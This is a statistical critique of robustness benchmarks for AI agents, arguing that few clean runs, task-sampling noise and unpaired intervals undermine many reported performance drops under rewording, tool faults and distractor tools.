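| DeepSeek-V4-Flash drops more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, APEX-Agents | 37.3 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max drops more than Hunyuan-3-High, APEX-Agents | 17.7 | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.1 drops more than GLM-5.2, APEX-Agents | 3.0 | 9.8 | 0.3 |

The averages are robust to run-to-run randomness because each model had its own clean runs, so the random errors partly cancel. All ten models also scored lower under perturbation on both benchmarks. If the perturbations had no effect, this would happen about once in a thousand times on each benchmark. However, averaging over models does not reduce task-sampling noise, because all ten attempted the same 25 tasks. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, task sampling alone would add a standard error of 4 points. The APEX-Agents average would still be distinguishable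 from zero as an estimate for similar tasks, but the Toolathlon average would not.

Four of the ten drops on APEX-Agents exceed 13.5 points, the threshold for significance at this noise level. The other six, from 1.0 to 12.8 points, could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call Kimi-K3 the most robust model on APEX-Agents, with a relative loss of 2.5%. One more clean success would have raised its clean score to 44.0 and its relative loss to 11.4%, placing it behind two other models. With one fewer clean success, its clean score would have been lower than its perturbed score.

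Their example of two models with equal clean scores is also weaker than it looks. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on clean tasks, then 54.1 and 36.4 under perturbation. Each perturbed score averages 300 runs, so those scores clearly differ. But the claim that Qwen3.8-Max is more fragile depends on the two models being equally good on clean tasks, and with only 25 clean runs each, that comparison has a standard error of 9 points.

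Xu and colleagues also conclude that perturbations affect Toolathlon more than APEX-Agents relative to clean scores, which are lower on Toolathlon. The relative drops were 26.4% on Toolathlon and 21.8% on APEX-Agents, but run noise gives the difference a standard error of about 6 points, so the data do not show which benchmark had the larger relative drop. In percentage points, the drop on APEX-Agents was more than twice as large.

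Comparisons between perturbation families are more reliable than comparisons between models because the shared clean run cancels out. Five models have results for each family, which gives 125 runs per family on each benchmark. At a within-task variance of 0.11, two families need to differ by about 8 points to be distinguishable. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request was far more damaging than any other perturbation. On APEX-Agents, incorrect procedures were only slightly more damaging than several other families, so the results don't establish which family was worst.

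The "missing" families also change what the agent has to do. When it can't finish without the deleted information, it must ask for it, and a simulated user then supplies it. The agent can therefore fail by not asking, which the clean task never tested. So even without run-to-run randomness, some differences within a pair may not come from the edited text alone.

Two smaller findings rest on a few runs of Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21.1 points, about four times as much as removing a tool or adding a fake one. That is a net loss of four runs out of 19, compared with one out of 19 for removing a tool and one out of 23 for adding a fake one. Xu and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive. Successful runs also used 73% more tokens on average under perturbation because a few got stuck in loops, although the median hardly changed. If 1% of all runs looped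 regardless of condition, 300 perturbed runs would contain three on average, while 25 clean runs would contain none 78% of the time, so the clean average would usually be too low.

### Were the clean runs really that noisy?

The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Toolathlon suggest much less noise. Toolathlon scores are pass/fail, so the model's clean score of 28.0% means it solved seven of 25 tasks. According to the paper's audit of failures, 20 of the 84 perturbed runs on those seven tasks failed, which leaves 64 successes. The reported perturbed score is 21.4%, or 64 out of 299 (the paper leaves out unscored runs). So at most one perturbed success came from the 18 tasks that the model had failed without perturbation.

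Twenty losses against at most one gain would be overwhelming evidence if the pairs were independent, but each task's twelve pairs share one clean run. Suppose the perturbations had no effect, and the agent solved each of those seven tasks 76% of the time (64/84) in either condition and never solved the rest. The same pattern would appear whenever all seven clean runs succeeded, which would happen with probability 0.76⁷, or about 15%. The probability would be lower if the failures were concentrated in a few tasks. The within-task variance in this scenario is 0.05, which is not low for Toolathlon.

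*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports three runs of each of 108 tasks for 17 model configurations. With three runs per task, dividing the share of tasks that had both successes and failures by three gives an estimate of the within-task variance. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, at least one run succeeded on 27.8% of tasks and all three succeeded on 12.0%, so the estimate is (0.278 − 0.120)/3, or about 0.05. Across all configurations, the estimates range from 0.03 to 0.11 and average 0.07.

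One model's results are therefore not enough to distinguish a harmful perturbation with little noise from a harmless one with ordinary noise and a lucky clean run, but the results of all ten models are. Their drops on Toolathlon all lie between 3.7 and 9.0 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Even with the variance of 0.05, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and one as small as 1.9 would occur less than 1% of the time. The clean runs probably varied less than they do on the full benchmark, perhaps because the 25 tasks are those that finished within the computing budget. This makes the average drop on Toolathlon more reliable than the table suggests.

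It also undermines the ranking of models there. When every model loses about the same number of points, dividing by the clean score mostly sorts the models by how well they did on clean tasks. GLM-5.2 ranks last, with a relative loss of 55.6%, but it solved only four clean tasks. If it had solved three, its relative loss would have been 41%.

GPT-5.6-Sol's clean score on Toolathlon is 34.0%, but 25 pass/fail runs can only give 32% or 36% near that value. Excluding unscored runs would not explain the score, because no number of successes out of 25 or fewer runs rounds to 34.0%. Seventeen successes in 50 runs would give 34.0%, so this model may have had two clean runs per task, although the paper describes one.

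A larger discrepancy affects the paper's most striking result, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fall from 88.0 to 47.0 on APEX-Agents. The audit covers every case where this model succeeded in the clean run and failed in a perturbed one, but it lists only ten on APEX-Agents. If scoring were pass/fail, the scores would correspond to 22 clean successes and 141 successes in 300 perturbed runs, which would require at least 123 such cases. APEX-Agents as used here awards partial credit, which could reconcile the figures. But ten complete failures account for at most 3.3 of the 41 points, so nearly all of the loss would have to come from runs that lost credit without being counted as failures. Yet the clean scores of this model and seven others are exact multiples of 4, as pass/fail scoring would produce. The drop is far too large to be run noise, but it is unclear what it measures.

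### ReliabilityBench and the two-episode effect

*ReliabilityBench*, from January 2026, has more repetition but fewer tasks. It tests two agent designs on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and e-commerce. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reviews its failures. At each of three levels of rewording, each design ran every task twice with injected faults and twice without, for a total of 160 runs per level for each model.

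Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% (155 successes) with the original wording to 88.1% (141 successes) with the strongest rewording. If the runs are independent, this 8.75-point drop has a standard error of 2.9 points and a p-value of about 0.003. The calculation is reasonable for these 20 tasks and, if anything, overstates the uncertainty. The drop in GPT-4o's success rate, from 95.0% to 88.75%, is further evidence that the rewording lowers success.

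For a claim about similar tasks, the unit of analysis is the task, and each task has eight runs per level. The standard error then depends on how the 14 additional failures are distributed across tasks. The paper gives results by domain but not by task, so the table illustrates four possible distributions.

| Additional failures by task | Standard error (points) | p-value (t-test on 20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
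| One on each of 14 tasks | 1.3 | below 0.0001 |
| Two on each of seven tasks | 2.7 | 0.005 |
| Four on each of three tasks, two on a fourth | 4.2 | 0.05 |
| Eight on one task, six on another | 6.1 | 0.17 |

In the last case, the rewording would have broken two of the 20 tasks and had no effect on the others, which would be weak evidence of how it would affect another 20. If some tasks improved, the p-value could be higher still. The domain results make that case less likely. For ReAct without faults, 87.5% of travel runs succeeded, and both trials succeeded in 75% of the pairs. The other 25% of pairs had at least one failure. That is exactly twice the 12.5% failure rate for runs, so each of those pairs had one failure and one success. The figures for support and e-commerce show the same pattern, and scheduling had no failures.

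So in that part of the experiment, whenever one trial failed, the other trial at the same setting succeeded. Rewording may still have lowered the probability of success, but it did not make any of those tasks impossible. If this holds for the other settings too, no task failed more than four of its eight runs, which rules out the last row. The domain percentages require a number of runs divisible by 24, but five tasks at three levels with two trials would give 30.

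A separate experiment on faults had 320 runs, 80 for each of four conditions.

| Injected faults | Successes in 80 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 | 98.75% |
| Partial responses only | 78 | 97.5% |
| A mixture of faults | 77 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 | 93.75% |

The abstract reports that rate limits have the largest impact, 2.5 points below the mixture of faults. This is a difference of two runs, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 70% of the time. Even rate limits and timeouts, the two extremes, differ by only four runs (p ≈ 0.2). The comparison also cannot show how much harm rate limits do, because the baseline is the mixture rather than fault-free runs. *ReliabilityBench* suggests that the mixture did better than rate limits alone because a variety of faults may help agents adapt, but chance is enough to explain a two-run difference.

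*ReliabilityBench* has no stronger evidence for its conclusion that the simpler ReAct agent design is more robust than Reflexion. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, ReAct fell from 78 successes in 80 runs to 72 under the strongest rewording, a loss of six, while Reflexion fell from 77 to 69, a loss of eight. ReAct also recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. That difference is larger but could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13).

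### What happened when others checked a robustness gap

No independent group appears to have re-analysed either benchmark. The closest precedent is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which tested language models on school mathematics. It turned 100 questions from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and generated 50 new versions of each by changing names and numbers. Each of 25 models answered the original questions once, along with the 5,000 new ones. Most scored lower on the new versions, and the paper concluded that the models were not reasoning formally. Its design closely resembles that of AgentPerturb, with one small clean set as the baseline for a much larger perturbed one.

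Ivanova and colleagues tested whether the gaps were statistically significant in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). They had only overall scores, so they could not pair results by question. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. To test for a general trend, they took one model from each of seven families, since models in the same family are not independent evidence. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest.

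Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models, which gave them results for every question. They fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression and resampled whole templates 2,000 times. Eight models showed a significant drop when tested individually. After a Holm correction for 20 tests, only phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

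The general trend is stronger than these counts suggest. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. But the 20 results are not independent, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If the numbers in those questions happened to be easy, all the models would score higher on them. Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions do contain larger numbers, and four of the eight drops were no longer significant once this was accounted for.

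The ICLR Blogposts re-analysis shows how this could happen in one template. The original question involved 62 toys, and the new versions involve between 100 and 500. A simple model of arithmetic errors predicts that Phi-3.5-mini gets all three sums in the question right 82.1% of the time with the new range and 86.6% of the time with a range around the original values. This predicted loss of 4.5 points is close to the 5.9 points that Phi-3.5-mini lost on the whole benchmark.

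The original scores that Długosz and colleagues reprint for comparison also appear to contain a copying error, which a significance test would not reveal. Five base models have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new questions as their instruction-tuned counterparts. Two of the four significant differences in the first re-analysis involve these base models, Gemma-7b, which lost 24.4 points, and Llama-3-8B, which gained 13.6. In the rerun, Gemma-7b lost 0.3 points and Llama-3-8B lost 7.6.

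*GSM-Symbolic* also included a harsher perturbation, which adds an irrelevant clause to each question. The first re-analysis found a significant drop for all 25 models, and the p-value for each of the two sets of seven was 0.016, the lowest this two-sided test can give with seven models. One set of 100 clean answers was enough because the effects were large.

Even a large effect can be attributed to the wrong cause. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested 2026 frontier models on these questions and found that some of the added clauses could reasonably change the answer. Without the flawed questions, the drop was much smaller. More runs would only have given a more precise estimate of the flawed questions' effect. The same risk applies to any benchmark in which one language model writes the perturbations and another approves them.

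### The case for running each task once

An evaluator with a fixed budget who wants to estimate a single score has a strong argument for running each task once and spending the money on more tasks. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, ran each of eight agents eight times on 480 tasks, for a total of 30,720 runs. The best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 24.0%, with a 95% interval from 20.7% to 27.3%, which implies a standard error of 1.7 points. One run per task would have given a standard error of about 1.9 points at an eighth of the cost. The repeats were still useful for measuring consistency, showing that Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.7% of the tasks at least once but only 13.4% all eight times.

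Repeats matter more for a paired gap, as the planning formulas showed, but adding tasks also reduces run noise. Xu and colleagues used 325 runs per model on 25 tasks, although Vidgen and colleagues had published 480 tasks. With about the same number of runs, they could have covered 162 tasks, running each once clean and once under a randomly chosen perturbation. If true effects vary by 10 points across tasks and by another 10 across perturbations, this would have cut the standard error of a model's average drop from 7.2 points to 3.8. However, it would not have shown how an agent responds to all twelve perturbations on any one task. AgentPerturb is therefore broad in perturbations and models but not in tasks, so the defence of breadth doesn't really apply to it.

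Adding tasks costs more when an evaluator has to write them. According to *The Tool Decathlon*, each Toolathlon task took a graduate student four to six hours to implement, plus about five hours for each round of checking. Running a task once cost less than a dollar for most models. An evaluator who has used all the existing tasks should therefore repeat them before writing new ones. Repetition was even cheaper for *ReliabilityBench*, whose 480 runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 12 cents in total. Ten times as many runs would have cost $1.20 and reduced the standard error for its 20 tasks from 2.9 points to 0.9.

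Single runs are also enough when the effect is large or the claim is about an average over many models. Readers still need an error bar, and the paired standard error over the 25 tasks provides one without repeat runs. Publishing the outcome of every run would let readers calculate it for any comparison in the paper.

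## Perturbation benchmarks that repeat both conditions

*AgentPerturb* used hundreds of perturbed runs per model but only 25 clean ones, so a few lucky clean successes could make performance appear to drop under every perturbation. Repeating the clean tasks too removes most of that risk. Studies still need an error bar for the gap between the two conditions, but few that repeat both calculate one from their runs.

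### Five runs and five paraphrases

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 165 questions of GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. (An earlier audit had found errors in the other 24 of the original 50 airline tasks.) Each model ran every unaltered task five times. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In other conditions, the tools returned faults or the data format changed. For example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and times moved to a 12-hour clock.

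Most models scored near the maximum of 1 for faults and format changes, which means they lost almost no accuracy. Scores varied more between models under paraphrasing. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on *τ-bench*, but several had pronounced drops on GAIA.

The protocol specifies five runs per task for measuring consistency and five paraphrases per task. It doesn't specify the number of runs per paraphrase or the number of runs for the fault and format conditions. A robustness score could therefore be based on five perturbed runs per task or on only one. The table shows how this number affects the standard error of the ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy, counting only run noise. The values are for a model that solves 60% of clean tasks, with five clean runs and the median within-task variance from SWE-bench Verified (0.11).

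| Benchmark | Five perturbed runs per task | One perturbed run per task |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, 165 questions | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| *τ-bench*, 26 tasks | 0.07 | 0.12 |

On GAIA, a ratio of 0.9 would be at least two standard errors below 1 in either case, so the large drops there are probably real. On τ-bench, the same ratio would be within normal run-to-run variation. Even with five perturbed runs per task, two models' ratios would have to differ by about 0.19 for a reader to tell which model was more robust. Capping the ratio at 1 also lowers the noisier scores slightly, as the null comparisons showed.

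Rabanser and colleagues also report that robustness has no systematic relationship with the difficulty of GAIA questions. But Level 3 has only 26 questions, and a model that solves 40% of them would have a standard error of about 0.10 on its ratio, even with five runs in each condition. That much noise could easily hide a moderate relationship in any single model's results.

Some paraphrases also change more than the wording. One GAIA-style question in the paper is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Its first paraphrase names Paris directly, so the agent no longer has to work out the city. If many paraphrases simplify the task this way, the average drop understates the harm from informal wording.

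### Separating wording effects from run noise

Suppose the booking agent solves a task with probability 0.6 however the customer words it, while a second agent always succeeds on 60% of possible wordings and always fails on the rest. If the evaluator draws five random wordings and runs each agent once on each wording, both agents succeed on each run with probability 0.6, independently of the other runs. Their results therefore follow the same distribution, and the evaluator can't use those five outcomes to tell whether an agent is sensitive to wording or merely inconsistent.

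The algebra gives the same answer. Let q_j be the success probability with wording j, and let q̄ be the average over all wordings. The variance of one run with a random wording is

q̄(1 − q̄) = variance of q_j across wordings + average of q_j(1 − q_j)

The first term on the right is the wording effect and the second is run noise. Running each wording once reveals only their sum.

A second run of each wording distinguishes the two agents. The first agent's two runs disagree for 48% of wordings (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), while the second agent's never do. In a real test, the evaluator estimates the noise variance as half the share of wordings whose two runs disagree. To estimate the variance between wordings of the same task, the evaluator averages the two runs of each wording, computes the variance of those averages within each task, and subtracts half the noise variance. If runs disagree for 20% of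 wordings, the noise variance is 0.10. If the averages have a variance of 0.09, the wording variance is 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04, or a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

For a fixed number of runs, repeating wordings to get this information makes the estimate of paraphrasing's average effect less precise. With those values and ten runs per task, the variance of the task's average is 0.014 for ten wordings run once each, 0.018 for five wordings run twice each, and 0.050 for one wording run ten times. Running each paraphrase once is therefore the right design for estimating an average over wordings. It fails only when someone wants to know which wordings cause trouble, or whether wording matters more than chance.

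Another check needs no extra runs if the clean tasks already have repeats. Five clean runs of a task differ only by run noise, while five paraphrases run once each also differ by wording. If the average within-task variance is 0.10 for the clean runs and 0.14 for the paraphrases, the difference of 0.04 estimates the wording variance. This assumes that the original wording behaves like one more paraphrase, which would be wrong if the model had seen the benchmark in training. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* needed this like-for-like comparison. Rabanser and colleagues have the clean runs for it, and they also have the paraphrased runs if they ran each wording once.

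### Very few of the injected faults reach the agent

Few faults reach the agent, which explains the high scores for fault robustness more simply than good recovery does. The nominal fault rate is 0.2 per call, but in the code that Rabanser and colleagues print, the injector gives each faulted call up to three chances to go through, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees an error only if all three attempts fail, which happens 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). About 2% of all calls therefore return a fault to the agent.

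A run with three calls would meet a fault 6% of the time, compared with 49% at the nominal rate, and a run with ten calls would meet one 19% of the time. If an agent made ten calls per run and half of the faults it met ruined the run, its ratio would still be about 0.90, which is within ordinary noise of 1 on 26 tasks. This test would therefore give both a good agent and a fairly bad one a score near the ceiling. More runs would help separate them, but delivering more faults would help much more.

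### Four runs and a standard deviation

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran every task four times in each condition and published a mean and a standard deviation for every score. By its own count it tested 24 models, and the results have 25 rows because several models ran both with and without extended reasoning. "User noise" alters what the simulated customer says, for example by adding contradictions or changing the subject. "Tool noise" alters what the tools return, through failures, truncated data or misleading content. The tasks were a quarter of those in *τ²-bench* (a successor to *τ-bench*) and VitaBench, plus 500 search questions that require facts from several documents. The search questions have no simulated user, so only tool noise applies.

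The headline result is an average relative drop in accuracy of 20.8%. The published scores imply an average gap of about 10 percentage points.

A standard deviation over runs measures how much single runs vary, so the gap between two four-run means has a standard error of √((s_c² + s_p²)/4), where s_c and s_p are the clean and perturbed standard deviations. Four runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, so the table uses the published standard deviations pooled across all 25 rows.

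| Condition | Average clean score | Average gap (points) | Smallest and largest gap | Standard error of one model's gap | Gaps above 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *τ²-bench*, tool noise | 64% | 22 | 13 to 31 | 1.8 | 25 of 25 |
| *τ²-bench*, user noise | 64% | 7 | 2 to 12 | 1.9 | 22 of 25 |
| VitaBench, tool noise | 41% | 10 | 3 to 15 | 1.9 | 23 of 25 |
| VitaBench, user noise | 41% | 8 | 0 to 13 | 1.9 | 24 of 25 |
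| Search, tool noise | 36% | 7 | −1 to 16 | 1.8 | 23 of 25 |

The effect of tool noise on *τ²-bench* is much larger than run noise for every model, averaging about twelve standard errors. The search gaps are smaller relative to run noise. A typical gap is two or three times the standard deviation of a single run, so one run per condition would often have left it in doubt. Four runs per condition are enough to distinguish the gap from run noise for most models, but not for GPT-4.1, which lost 2 points, or DeepSeek-V3-0324, which gained 1.

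The published standard deviations for clean search runs average 2.9 points, but the score on 500 independent questions would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points even if the agent had a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, which is the chance that produces the most variation. Either something such as server load or a change in the search tool shifted the scores of whole runs, or the published figures measure something other than variation between complete runs. In the first case, the standard errors in the table are right only if clean and perturbed runs were equally exposed to the cause.

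Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise across model families and scenarios. On *τ²-bench* the difference is large, with 22 points for tool noise and 7 for user noise. On VitaBench the difference averages less than 2 points, and user noise has the larger effect in five of the 25 rows.

A standard deviation over runs doesn't include the variation that comes from which tasks were sampled. Suppose a sample has 70 tasks and the true effects have a standard deviation of 30 points across them. Task sampling alone would then give every gap a standard error of 3.6 points, twice the run noise in the table. A 22-point gap would still be about six standard errors from zero, but a 7-point gap would be only about two, which is borderline. Averaging over models wouldn't help, for the same reason as in *AgentPerturb*.

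The perturbations are adversarial. Wang and colleagues tuned the instructions of the model that writes them to lower the score of a strong reference agent (they give o3 as the example) while keeping the tasks solvable. The average drop therefore measures the damage done by a tuned attack, and ordinary bad luck with tools and users might do less. They also propose a stricter score that counts a success only if no step shows a deviation caused by the noise. A clean run cannot show such a deviation, so using this score in only one condition would produce a drop by definition.

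### An interval on every drop

*AgentRobustBench* runs each task only once per condition, but it gives a 95% interval for each drop in performance, which the two previous studies leave the reader to work out. It tests 21 models on 199 short tool-calling tasks under 22 perturbations. The intervals come from a bootstrap over tasks. The paper attributes all the uncertainty to the choice of tasks, on the grounds that decoding is deterministic. That is doubtful even at temperature zero, but the intervals include run noise anyway.

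The team trained ToolRL-DR-Full, a small model, on perturbed examples. Its accuracy changed by −0.171 ± 0.110 when a second tool appeared with the same name and description as the correct one, and this interval excludes zero. When the tool list gained related but incorrect tools with different names, accuracy changed by −0.065 ± 0.095, an interval that includes zero.

The second result might have excluded zero too with a different analysis. The half-width of 0.095 is what comes out of treating the clean and perturbed scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks:

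1.96 × √(0.643 × 0.357/199 + 0.578 × 0.422/199) ≈ 0.096

But both conditions used the same 199 tasks, and the model went from 128 successes to 115. A paired interval depends on how many tasks changed outcome. If fewer than about 45 did, the net loss of 13 would be significant by the usual paired standard error. The paper uses a paired bootstrap to compare its models with a baseline, so only the drops lack a paired analysis.

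The first result has the opposite problem, because the two conditions did not contain the same tasks. The width of the interval implies about 127 perturbed tasks, but the clean score of 64.3% covers all 199. If the model solved 75% of the other 72 tasks in the clean condition, its clean score on the 127 would be 58%, and the drop would be 11 points instead of 17. If it solved half of those 72, the drop would be 25 points. The interval does not account for this error, because resampling reproduces the mismatch.

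The mismatch may also explain some surprising gains. MUA-RL-32B scored 68.3% on all the clean tasks and 74.0% with the duplicate tool, and the paper suggests that distractors can help large models tell tools apart. The gain is within its interval of ± 9.7 points, and an easier subset of tasks would also produce it. In the condition with related incorrect tools, which includes all 199 tasks, the same model lost 6 points.

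Many other drops are far too large to be chance, but some may partly reflect the scoring rule. Qwen3-8B lost 0.5 points when its first tool call timed out and 63.8 points when the call returned an error for invalid or expired credentials. An agent gets credit only if it makes the correct call again. That rule is sensible after a timeout, but an agent that stops and tells the user about a credentials error scores zero, even though it has arguably done the right thing.

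The biggest drops come from adding a tool with an abbreviated name, which lowered o4-mini's score by about 60 points. In the printed example, only the abbreviated tool counts as correct, even though the user's request is unchanged and the original tool is still on the list. Repeated runs could not show whether such a drop reflects a problem with the agent or with the answer key.

### Ten worlds from identical snapshots

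*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the design most worth copying. It tests agents in Minecraft, a video game where progress depends on finding resources such as buried diamonds. Standard agent tools read the game's stored map, so an agent that issues a command to mine diamonds goes straight to ore it has never seen. The perturbed condition limits the tools to what the agent has seen or touched. This changes the available information rather than introducing a fault, but the statistical problem is the same.

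Each model played in ten worlds, five times per world in each condition, always starting from an identical saved state. The analysis averages the five runs in each condition, pairs the averages by world, and bootstraps whole worlds, so repeated runs in one world don't count as independent tests.

The table gives the loss from restricting the tools, with 95% intervals. The survival score runs from 0 to 300 and rises with the most advanced milestone reached. The discovery score is the number of item types collected.

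| Model | Loss in survival score | Loss in item types |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 43.6 (36.4 to 50.8) | 35.1 (29.9 to 40.5) |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 37.2 (30.8 to 44.2) | 13.9 (5.7 to 23.3) |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 40.0 (33.0 to 46.6) | 19.8 (14.4 to 25.8) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 32.2 (25.4 to 40.0) | 14.5 (8.4 to 20.8) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35.8 (24.6 to 49.6) | 20.0 (16.1 to 24.2) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 10.0 (−0.4 to 23.2) | −0.6 (−4.5 to 4.2) |

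Ten of the twelve intervals exclude zero. Bootstrap intervals from only ten worlds are too narrow. Intervals based on the t distribution would be about 22% wider, but the same ten would still exclude zero. For the first four models in the table, the survival loss was positive in all ten worlds, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times for a single model.

Both exceptions come from the weakest model, and they don't show that it is robust. It scored only 56 on survival with full information, so it seldom got far enough for hidden diamonds to matter, and its interval for item types includes a loss of about a fifth.

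Yi and colleagues also removed a source of noise that affects most agent tests, the response time of the model's server. Game time advances only while a tool is running or the character is dead, so slow responses during one condition's runs can't lower its score by using up the time limit.

They also took the useful precaution of predicting where the restriction should make no difference. They divided the game into eleven stages and ran DeepSeek v4.1 Flash on each one separately. In the five stages with no hidden target, it succeeded in 148 of 150 runs with restricted tools and 149 of 150 with full information. In the five stages that required finding something hidden, it succeeded in 41 runs with restricted tools and 125 with full information. If the restricted software had generally slowed or confused the agent, performance should also have dropped in the stages with no hidden target, although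 success rates that close to 100% could hide a small effect. The contrast is convincing evidence about the mechanism, but all of these runs took place in one world, so it provides little evidence about how the size of the effect varies between worlds.

To find out how much of the loss came from the tools, Yi and colleagues gave the tools full information but kept the agent's own observations restricted. This recovered 70% of the loss for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash (48% to 92%) and 98% for GLM 5.3 Flash (81% to 121%). The study does not cap its ratios. Cutting off the GLM interval at 100% would have hidden how uncertain that estimate was.

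### The four designs side by side

| Study | Tasks | Runs per task in each condition | Unit of resampling | Interval on the gap | What clears the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | 165 GAIA questions, 26 *τ-bench* tasks | Five clean; five paraphrases with no stated number of runs each; no stated number for faults and formats | Not stated | None at 95%; charts show one standard error | Probably the pronounced drops from paraphrasing on GAIA |
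| Wang and colleagues | A quarter of *τ²-bench* and VitaBench, 500 search questions | Four | None | None; standard deviation of each score | Tool noise on *τ²-bench* for every model; most other gaps, for the tasks tested |
| *AgentRobustBench* | 199, fewer under some perturbations | One | Task, without pairing | 95% | The largest drops, though the scoring of some is doubtful |
| Yi and colleagues | Ten worlds | Five | World, paired | 95% | Ten of twelve losses |

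The first three studies could be improved without new runs. Two of them already have several outcomes for each clean task, and the models' individual answers from the third are public. Subtracting the clean results from the perturbed results for each task that appears in both conditions would give a paired interval for every gap in those studies.
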